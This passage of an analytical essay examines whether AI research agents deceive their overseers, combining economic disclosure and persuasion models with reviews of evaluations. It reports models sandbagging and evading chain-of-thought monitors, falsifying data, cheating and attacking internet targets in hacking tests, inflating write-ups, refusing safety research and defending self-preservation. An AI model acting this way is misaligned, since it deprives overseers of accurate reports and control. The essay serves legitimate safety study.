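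The simplest way for this to go wrong would be for a model to exaggerate the damage in its strike reports. During the Vietnam War, the US Army judged units partly by how many enemies they said they had killed, and many officers inflated the figures. A model might learn to do the same if commanders' approval of its reports fed into its training score.

A scheming model in a weapon would be rarer and harder to deal with. Miller mentions the precaution of freezing the model's weights before a mission. If a military did this, nobody could modify the model any more, which is the condition under which Hubinger's robot stops pretending. Commanders could still withdraw the weapon, which would give the model some reason to keep behaving well.

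Like the missile, much scientific equipment has no stake in anything. A DNA sequencer can give wrong readings, but it gains nothing from a biologist's mistake. The research agent is more like the drones that run on the same model.

### What the chimpanzees couldn't say

Some researchers think claims about AI scheming go well beyond the evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The group works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

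In the ape studies, a chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The studies seemed successful until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the signs systematically. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated demands for an orange.

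Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in scheming research: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague theory and loaded language. In one well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind to trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a visual puzzle for it. People who retell the story tend to leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In an early sandbagging study, experimenters told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which is also what we would expect from a model that simply follows instructions.

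They also doubt that a model has aims of its own to hide. A model can take on many roles, as an actor does, and deceiving someone in one role doesn't show that the model has its own reasons to deceive.

But Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They accept that badly specified rewards can lead to harmful behaviour, that training text is full of people plotting, and that agents already set their own intermediate goals. They criticise the evidence available in mid-2025, but leave the theoretical argument mostly intact.

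One reply to the point about roles is that control can fail whether or not the system "intends" anything. Chen and colleagues define deception by its effects. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that doesn't match the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. Suppose an agent's report persuades an overseer that a safety measure doesn't work, although the agent's records show that it does. The overseer drops the measure and gives the report a high score. The company loses the safeguard whether the report came from a plan, a habit or a role.

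This seems right for the purposes of control, and Summerfield and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to judge models by how they function. It is less helpful for deciding what to do next. Better grading might stop a model from habitually writing flattering reports, but a schemer would adapt to it. The definition also depends on what counts as a benefit to the system, which is hard to judge without some idea of its goals. So even people who don't care whether models have intentions still need proper control conditions.

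### Current disagreement

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the risk of AI systems taking over by late 2029 is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's ratings, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A few days later, he said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen.

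Christiano's worry starts with reward-seeking. He and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, argued that developers train models to get high scores rather than to help people, and that the models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that models can notice tests, and reports his view that they already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

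Christiano's figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, because they depend partly on how quickly companies build superintelligence, and because a takeover could come from reward-seekers as well as schemers. Carlsmith assumes a capable model already exists and asks only why it behaves well.

Others are more pessimistic about the aims AI will have. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. On this view, superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and the expected result of building it with anything like current methods is human extinction. Carlsmith (2025) responds to this school of thought in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, arguing that an AI with quite alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the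 situations that matter.

The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem "pretty nice", as Patel (2026) puts it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Good behaviour is some evidence against crude reward-seeking, at least when the model could have gained reward by cheating and didn't. It is much weaker evidence against scheming.

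## What do sandbagging, hiding results and steering conclusions do to an overseer's knowledge?

If an agent sandbags, its overseer will underestimate what it can do. If it hides results, the overseer's evidence will have gaps, and the overseer may not know where they are. If it steers conclusions, the overseer may come to believe something false even if every sentence in the agent's report is true. Economists have studied similar problems for decades, usually between employers and workers or buyers and sellers, and much of their reasoning applies to research agents.

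### Sandbagging: the overseer can't see effort

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes an employer who can see a venture's profit but not the worker's effort. Profit depends on effort and luck, so the employer has to infer the effort. More profit usually suggests more effort, but Milgrom gives an example where it doesn't. Luck adds either 0 or 1 to the profit, with equal probability, and effort adds between 0 and 0.9. A profit of 1.0 then requires good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 requires bad luck and a little effort.

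This problem is harder for someone testing an AI agent, because the score also depends on the agent's ability, which is usually what the tester wants to measure. Testers can ignore effort when they test an ordinary machine. A low score then means low ability or bad luck, and repeating the test will show which. A strategic agent could also score low because it chose to do badly.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusing a task on safety grounds. Overseers can see a refusal. Sandbagging is harder to spot because the agent is performing below its real ability, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that the overseer may not know what that ability is.

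Here is a made-up example. Half of all agents are able to do a certain task. An able agent that tries will pass the test half the time, and an agent without the ability never passes. If every agent tries, one failure leaves a 33% chance that the agent is able, and ten failures in a row leave only about 0.1%. Now suppose that a fraction *s* of the able agents always fail on purpose. After *n* failures,

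P(able) = (*s* + (1 − *s*)/2<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 + *s* + (1 − *s*)/2<sup>*n*</sup>).

If *s* is 0.2, the chance that the agent is able is 37.5% after one failure and 16.7% after ten. It never falls below one in six, however many tests the overseer runs, because repetition rules out bad luck but not sandbagging. If all able agents sandbagged, the chance would stay at 50% and the overseer would learn nothing from the tests.

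Passing a test is still good evidence that an agent has the ability, since agents without it never pass. Unfortunately, when a company tests for dangerous abilities, people are reassured by failures, and an agent that has the ability can fail on purpose.

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out when a rational agent would gain by underperforming. In their model, an agent wants to do dangerous things and takes a series of tests that measure how dangerous it is. If its total score reaches a limit, the developers retrain it or shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can do as it likes for a further *T′* steps. If it gains μ on average from its favourite action, then

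value to the agent = expected reward during the tests + P(release) × *T′* × μ.

The second term grows with *T′*, so the agent, like Hubinger's robot, will hold back now if it expects enough freedom later. In one set of simulations, the agent took 50 tests. Its favourite action scored 78.4 points on average, so choosing it every time would have earned about 3,900 points. The agent held back under both the 200-point and the 1,000-point limit, even when its time after release was only twice as long as the tests.

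This result is about an idealised agent that knows the limit and has dangerous aims, so it doesn't show how often real models sandbag. Dyer and colleagues also propose a statistical test meant to separate sandbagging from incompetence using only the scores. The test is based on the same model of the agent, so it would presumably work best on agents that reason in roughly this way.

When an agent fails at a research task, the failure affects what the overseer believes about the idea being tested as well as the agent. Suppose an overseer asks an agent to get a cheaper training method working, and a week later the agent reports that it couldn't. The method may be no good, the agent may not be skilled enough, or it may not have tried. An overseer who has seen the agent do excellent work on similar problems will probably blame the method, so the better the agent's reputation, the more likely its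 deliberate failures are to make the overseer reject good ideas.

### Steering: true sentences and a wrong conclusion

Researchers often call a result "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Suppose an agent tests whether a new training method improves 20 separate skills, and in fact it improves none of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is

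1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64.

So 64% of the time the agent can truthfully write that the method produced a significant improvement in, say, arithmetic. It doesn't have to conceal the other 19 tests, since it could put arithmetic in the summary and the rest in an appendix that nobody reads.

The overseer reads the same sentence about arithmetic whether the agent planned only that test or ran 20 tests and picked a significant result, but the sentence is much stronger evidence for the method in the first case. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of giving a significant result if the method helps with every skill, and a 5% chance if it helps with none. A significant result from a single planned test is then 16 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't (0.80/0.05). With 20 tests, at least one significant result is only about 1.6 times as likely (1.00/0.64).

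An agent can also steer a conclusion through many small choices about how to analyse the data. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents datasets on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer, and agents with opposing beliefs analysed the same data. The instructions told every agent to be rigorous and didn't ask for any particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

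On immigration, the agents tended to find what they already believed. The gap in findings between agents with opposing views was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on the same question. A smaller gap remained even in shuffled data, where immigration had no connection with people's attitudes.

Miao and colleagues had a log of every model the agents tried, so they could see how the gap arose. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the gap widened again when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents found much the same negative link between immigration and welfare support, and each responded as a good statistician might. The anti-immigration agent treated the link as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries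 were distorting it and adjusted for them.

Little of this was visible in the finished reports. An AI reviewer checked summaries of the analyses for major errors and passed 86% of them. In a sample of 40, 78% passed review by at least two out of three humans with PhD-level statistical training. The AI reviewer's pass rates didn't differ significantly between the opposing sides. A reviewer who sees a single analysis can judge whether it is sound, but not whether the agent would have reported it if it had produced the opposite result.

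*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that telling agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly across nearly 5,000 runs, while instructions to look for supporting evidence had a much larger effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and the most confirmation-seeking ones. Miao's agents may have been more sensitive to belief because each had to choose among 100 models, which gave its belief many chances to affect the result.

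Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full transcripts. It rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking instructions and a little over a fifth of the others. So detailed records can help expose crude steering. But conclusions still shifted with the instructions among the runs the auditor accepted.

In both experiments, the researchers knew which way they had pushed each agent, which an overseer usually wouldn't know. But even an overseer who knew exactly what the agent's goal was and how it had designed its study could end up worse off.

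*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome honestly.

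The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. It then points to guilt in

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all cases. Half of those defendants are guilty (0.3/0.6), which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, and makes no mistake in reasoning.

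The prosecutor's investigation changes many verdicts without making the judge right more often. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge correctly acquits 40% of defendants and convicts the other 60%, but only half of those convictions are correct, so the judge is still right 70% of the time. A thorough investigation would have made every verdict correct.

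A research agent that proposes its own experiments can influence the overseer's decision by choosing what to test, much as a prosecutor can influence a judge by choosing what to investigate. Even if the overseer approves the plan and the agent reports the outcome honestly, the overseer may learn very little that helps with the decision.

### Hiding results: when silence is suspicious

Hiding results looks like the easiest of these behaviours to guard against, because an overseer could assume the worst whenever an agent leaves something out. Economists have worked out when this policy succeeds.

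Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about it, but may say nothing or be vague. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

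Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the best boxes disclose the contents first, so buyers start to expect less from sellers who stay silent. Sellers with the next best boxes then disclose too, and so on down to the empty boxes.

Milgrom reached the same conclusion for any kind of product. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. But Milgrom points out that this depends on a strong assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

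An overseer usually can't verify whether an AI agent has results it hasn't reported. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when publishing it wouldn't hurt the business. One of his explanations is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast at all, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and hope investors will think there is no news.

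*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies this idea to Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general who told senators dozens of times in 2007 that he couldn't recall events they asked about. The senators had to judge how much he knew as well as what had happened. About ten years later, the paper still called his motives "murky".

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an agent works on many projects. In each one, it obtains a result with probability 0.8, and otherwise it has nothing to report. Results range from 0 (very unfavourable) to 1 (very favourable), with every value equally likely, so the true average is 0.5. The agent wants the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. It can't invent or alter a result, but it can claim not to have one.

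Suppose first that the overseer expects the agent to be strategic. Let *y* be the overseer's estimate when the agent reports nothing. The agent will report any result above *y* and hide any result below it. Silence can then arise in two ways:

- The agent has no result. This has probability 0.2, and the average true value is 0.5.
- The agent is hiding a result. This has probability 0.8*y*, and the average true value is *y*/2.

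The overseer's estimate should equal the average over both:

*y* = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8*y* × *y*/2) / (0.2 + 0.8*y*)

Multiplying out gives

0.2*y* + 0.8*y*² = 0.1 + 0.4*y*²

4*y*² + 2*y* − 1 = 0

*y* = (√5 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.31.

So when the agent is silent, the overseer estimates the result at 0.31, and the agent hides results below that. The agent is silent on about 45% of projects, and in just over half of those it is hiding a result. The overseer's estimates are right on average, but the overseer can't tell which of these projects have a hidden result, or whether that result is mildly disappointing or terrible.

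Now suppose the overseer assumes the agent is non-strategic. Silence then seems to mean only that there is no result, so the overseer reads it as 0.5. The agent hides everything below 0.5. It is silent on 60% of projects (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and on the other 40% it reports results that average 0.75. The overseer's average estimate is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6,

although the truth is 0.5. When this agent is silent, the true average is actually 0.33.

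An overseer could also make the opposite mistake and suspect an honest agent. The correct estimate after silence would then be 0.5, but the overseer would use 0.31, so its average estimate would be 0.2 × 0.31 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.46.

| | The agent reports every result | The agent hides unfavourable results |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer reads silence as 0.5 | Average estimate 0.50; nothing hidden | Average estimate 0.60; a hidden result in 40% of projects |
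| The overseer reads silence as 0.31 | Average estimate 0.46; nothing hidden | Average estimate 0.50; a hidden result in 25% of projects |

In this example, misplaced trust distorts the average more than twice as much as misplaced suspicion. The weapons rules assume that a system doesn't shape information to mislead its operator. An overseer who makes the same assumption is in the top row, which is fine as long as the agent is honest.

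### What changes the answer

Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, gives a general equation for this kind of model and describes investors as giving silence some "benefit of doubt". For results spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation has a simple solution. If *p* is the probability that the agent has nothing to report, results below

*y* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*)

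stay hidden. When *p* is zero, nothing stays hidden, as in Grossman's example. But the benefit of the doubt grows quickly. If the agent comes up empty on only 1% of projects, it can still hide the worst 9% of its results. If half of its projects come to nothing, which seems quite plausible for research, it can hide the worst 41%.

Sandbagging makes an overseer less likely to suspect an agent of hiding results, because an overseer who underestimates the agent's ability will more readily believe that a project produced nothing.

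High expectations have a similar effect. Jiang shows that if investors start with a better opinion of a firm, they interpret its silence more favorably, and the firm discloses less. An overseer who is already fairly sure that a safety measure works may not be concerned when an agent fails to mention a test.

All these models assume that everyone knows what the sender wants. Grossman's seller wants a high price, so the buyer knows which way to adjust. An overseer may not know whether a research agent wants a safety measure to look good or bad. Suppose that, in the worked example, half of the agents want a high estimate and half want a low one. By symmetry, the overseer should read silence as 0.5. Agents that want a high estimate will hide everything below 0.5 and the others will hide everything above it, so 40% of projects will have a hidden result, the same share as when the overseer was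 naive. The estimates are right on average, but the overseer's suspicion no longer makes agents disclose more results.

An overseer may also lack the time to read every result. In another version of his model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An overseer who reads a two-page summary of several hundred experiments could reason the same way, but would need to know how many experiments there were.

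These calculations also favor the overseer by assuming that the agent never lies. Grossman's buyers can check the seller's claim by counting the apples when they open the box. If an agent can invent results that nobody can check, the overseer can't fully trust the results the agent reports either.

### A strike leaves a crater

Grossman also considers products whose quality is too hard to check even after the sale. Buyers can rarely tell how carefully a factory assembled a car, but they can see when it breaks down. Sellers can therefore offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers should be wary of a seller who refuses to offer one.

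A strike is a bit like the car. If the weapon reports that it destroyed a radar station but the station is still transmitting, the commander knows something is wrong. Commanders can't always check like this, especially in a place that nobody can safely enter, but the strike's effects exist separately from the weapon's report.

The overseer may know a research finding only through the agent's report. Even a complete set of files may not be enough to reveal sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors given full research records did not reliably tell sabotaged studies from honest ones.

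Independent information informs the overseer directly and can also make the agent more forthcoming. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed Dye's idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. They found that when investors learn bad news from elsewhere, managers may release information they had been withholding to show that things aren't as bad as investors fear.

The worked example shows why. Suppose the agent is hiding a result of 0.25 because the overseer takes silence to mean 0.31. The overseer then learns from another source that the true value is below 0.4. Repeating the algebra for values between 0 and 0.4 shows that the overseer should now take silence to mean about 0.12, so the agent does better by reporting 0.25.

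An overseer may get independent evidence that a finding is wrong only when people act on it, and only if the finding was positive. If an agent wrongly reports that a safety method works, the company will use the method, and it may eventually fail where people can see it. If the agent wrongly reports that the method doesn't work, the company will probably drop it, so nobody will see it work.

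## Do today's research agents deceive their overseers?

Today's AI models can deceive an overseer when someone tells them to, and some have become good at it. Without such instructions, they often overstate their results and sometimes falsify data. But Shenoy and colleagues conclude that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own. It is much harder to test whether a model would sabotage research to serve an aim of its own.

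It takes separate evidence to establish whether research agents can deceive their overseers, whether they do, and whether they would if they had more to gain and less chance of being caught. The ability to deceive doesn't show that an agent does so, and a long record of honest work doesn't show how it would act under greater temptation. Summerfield and colleagues objected on similar grounds to the early study in which a model was told to sandbag and did.

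### Deceiving on instruction

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, includes a direct test of sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both did, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

Another model then monitored each chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

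OpenAI also tested the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which sees a model's actions as well as its reasoning. This layer missed almost all the sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, even when nobody had told the models to hide it. That isn't very surprising, since a wrong answer looks the same whether the model gave it deliberately or by mistake. On the programming tasks, the layer caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and only 2.1% when Astra was told to evade detection. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

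Astra can hide some things, but it probably can't disguise a long and complicated plan as ordinary reasoning. In another test, OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a maths problem while writing software. Astra could solve these problems only with a long chain of thought, and a monitor that saw everything detected the secret work every time.

Sandbagging may not take much reasoning, because a model that knows the right answer only has to give a different one. Astra can also reason more than Sol without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

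Astra sometimes conceals its reasoning even when nobody asks it to. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy computer system and, in some runs, added that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. In those runs, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor no longer caught every attack, as it had when Astra didn't know about it. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. A similar notice made no difference in the sandbagging test, so Astra doesn't always respond this way.

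### Looking for sabotage nobody asked for

The Institute published two studies in April 2026 that tested whether models would sabotage research when given the chance. The first, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another AI model played the users and the company's computer systems.

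A job might be to write training examples that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or to choose a monitor for a model's traffic. The assistant could do less than its best on every job, which would usually leave the other model less changed than the company wanted, or closer to the assistant's own values.

An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Souly and colleagues read a sample of these and judged all of them false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. They can't completely rule out sabotage, but their best guess is that the models had misunderstood the scenario. Their evidence on GPT-5 is weaker because they couldn't read its full reasoning, as they could for the Claude models.

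They did find that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do safety research. Sometimes the models defended the behaviour that the research was supposed to remove, for instance by arguing that self-preservation is valid in some circumstances. In other cases, they objected that an AI system shouldn't help to train itself without human approval, or that the change was too large for them to make. Outside the experiment, when a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format descriptions of the study's scenarios, it also refused to assist with research involving deception.

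Refusals are a nuisance, but an overseer should much prefer them to sabotage, because the overseer can see a refusal and give the work to someone else.

In the second study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios and again found no unprompted sabotage. The two most recent models, Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, hardly ever refused.

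They also had a separate model write the first part of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning, and gave this to the tested model as the history of its own work. A good model would point out the problem and fix it. The table shows how often each model actively continued the sabotage instead. The last column gives the share of those cases in which the model's reasoning discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as innocent.

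| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Continued the sabotage | Hid it when continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | None found | 0% | No cases |

These percentages don't measure how often the models would sabotage real research, because real tasks don't usually start this way. Language models also tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so some of this behavior may be imitation. But UK AISI's own summary of the study points out that one model might take over work that another had begun, and it would then be useful for the second model to notice the sabotage. The Institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview hid what it was doing so much more often than the other models.

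The absence of unprompted sabotage is only partly reassuring. A model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks at random would still have about a 5% chance of completing 297 of them without a single case (0.99<sup>297</sup> ≈ 0.05). So if each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result suggests a rate below about 1% on tasks like these. But a company might run many thousands of such tasks, and a scheming model wouldn't choose at random when to sabotage. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

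The fall in refusals is harder to interpret. The Institute counts it as an improvement, and it is one if the newer models object less to safety research. It would be bad if they objected just as much but had stopped saying so. Kirk and colleagues found that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task, which might reflect reluctance, but the task might equally have been too hard.

### When a model might have a stake

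To test whether a model would deceive people for its own benefit, an experimenter has to guess what would benefit it. Souly and colleagues made the obvious guess that a model might want to stay as it is. In some scenarios the assistant worked on changing or monitoring itself, and in others it worked on a different model. This made no overall difference to how often the assistants refused.

The purpose of the research mattered much more. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused safety research far more often than general work such as improving a model's mathematics. This is some evidence that they weren't simply protecting themselves, although an assistant might also see a new model as its replacement. We can learn little about sabotage from this, because the researchers confirmed no cases in either version.

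OpenAI's system card includes results for Astra and Sol from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave the models a simulated research task on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Apollo was testing what the models were inclined to do, rather than what they could do on request. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or held back a correction.

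Here a model produced false research data and then misled a person about it, which shows that today's models can deceive an overseer unprompted. The reason is harder to establish. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At its earlier rate, we would expect about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly reduced falsification.

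A model determined to ruin the research probably wouldn't stop after reading an explanation of the harm. But a model that was misguidedly trying to help other AI systems would have stopped once it learned that false labels would hurt them, just as a model that was careless with data would. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between these last two.

Apollo also concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Apollo had only three days for testing, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of the samples.

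Some people at OpenAI suspect that Astra already sandbags. According to Transformer, a news site that covers AI, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, was "very worried" that the model was sandbagging or sabotaging itself "on safety related tasks it doesn't like". (The same article quotes OpenAI's admission about covert sandbagging without the word "reliably", which makes it sound more absolute than it was.)

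Williams is well placed to notice such a thing, but has expressed a worry without measuring how often it happens. When the Institute tested Astra in its safety-research scenarios, it found no sabotage and very few refusals. Williams could still be right, since OpenAI's own tests suggest that its monitors would usually miss covert sandbagging.

Astra's better behaviour in general has prompted a similar disagreement. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left a forbidden shortcut available. Sol made a serious attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, does not find such sudden drops encouraging. He thinks they suggest that OpenAI has superficially fixed particular problems without changing the drives behind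 them.

OpenAI's evidence against this is that it built several of its tests after it finished training Astra, and that it didn't create training exercises to match the forbidden shortcut. This is a reasonable answer, but the Institute then wrote a new test, and Astra did badly on it. In 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises, Astra went out of bounds and attacked targets on the internet. Its methods across the exercises included inventing fake identities to deceive software developers.

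After the Institute said more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Greenblatt seems to be right that the problem hadn't gone away. But if one clearer instruction prevents nearly all of it, the most likely cause is that the agent is too eager to finish its task. An agent with a secret aim would have less reason to care how the instruction was worded. Astra also often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so it may not have thought it was deceiving anyone.

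### Asking the agent afterwards

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) suggests that an overseer who suspects an agent of breaking the rules won't learn much by asking it.

The Institute counts it as cheating when a model breaks a task's rules, or goes outside its scope, to take a shortcut to the goal. It looked for cheating in its hacking exercises, where models must find a hidden string of characters by approved methods. All the models tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the Institute's AI monitor probably missed some cases.

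One of the exercises was impossible because of a mistake in how the Institute had set it up. The model kept trying. It eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the Institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

The models didn't consistently admit to what they had done when the Institute asked them about it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they mentioned the action but presented it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their chains of thought weren't reliable either, since many didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, though, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

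The Institute doesn't assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, but an overseer can be misled either way. Questioning a system, as Roff and Moyes recommend, fails if the system lies and also if it sincerely gives a wrong answer, as a driver who has misread the speed limit might when asked whether they were speeding.

More capable models cheated neither more nor less often than weaker ones. The Institute infers from this that the details of training make a large difference. That is mildly encouraging, since developers can change the training. But people had reported this kind of behaviour more than a year earlier, and developers still haven't got rid of it.

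### How much of this needs a strategic explanation?

The research group Epoch AI came across misreporting while testing whether two models could invent a new way to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips, then compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

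Both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. When the models couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. If luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

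The models' records show that both recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they were unhelpful, already known, or both. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They steered a conclusion in almost exactly the same way as the seaside hotel ranking, in which every figure was correct.

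They say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Simple error doesn't explain it well, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a result look worse than it is, and these all made the agent look better. Still, the agent may have developed this one-sided habit without a plan, because graders in training may have rewarded impressive write-ups.

The direction of the misreporting also helps distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. A reward-seeker exaggerates its success, while a schemer that wanted people to underestimate its research ability would understate it and have no reason to seek a higher score. So Epoch's results look much more like reward-seeking than sandbagging. Two newer models that already knew of the human method also failed to match it fully, which suggests that the work was difficult for them. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, based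 its method on the human one and didn't say so.

OpenAI's records of ordinary work support the same conclusion. Before releasing Astra, the company had it redo, in a simulation, the final step of 54,218 jobs that employees had given to coding agents. An AI monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. It rated 13.62% of the jobs, or about 7,400, a 1 or 2. Misbehaviour at this level is typically something like overstating confidence or success. Only 34 jobs received a 3, for actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. None received a 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader plan.

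That is more than 200 minor flags for every serious one. But the monitor judged these cases largely by reading Astra's chain of thought, which OpenAI found reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. A plan Astra never wrote down might have received a low rating or none.

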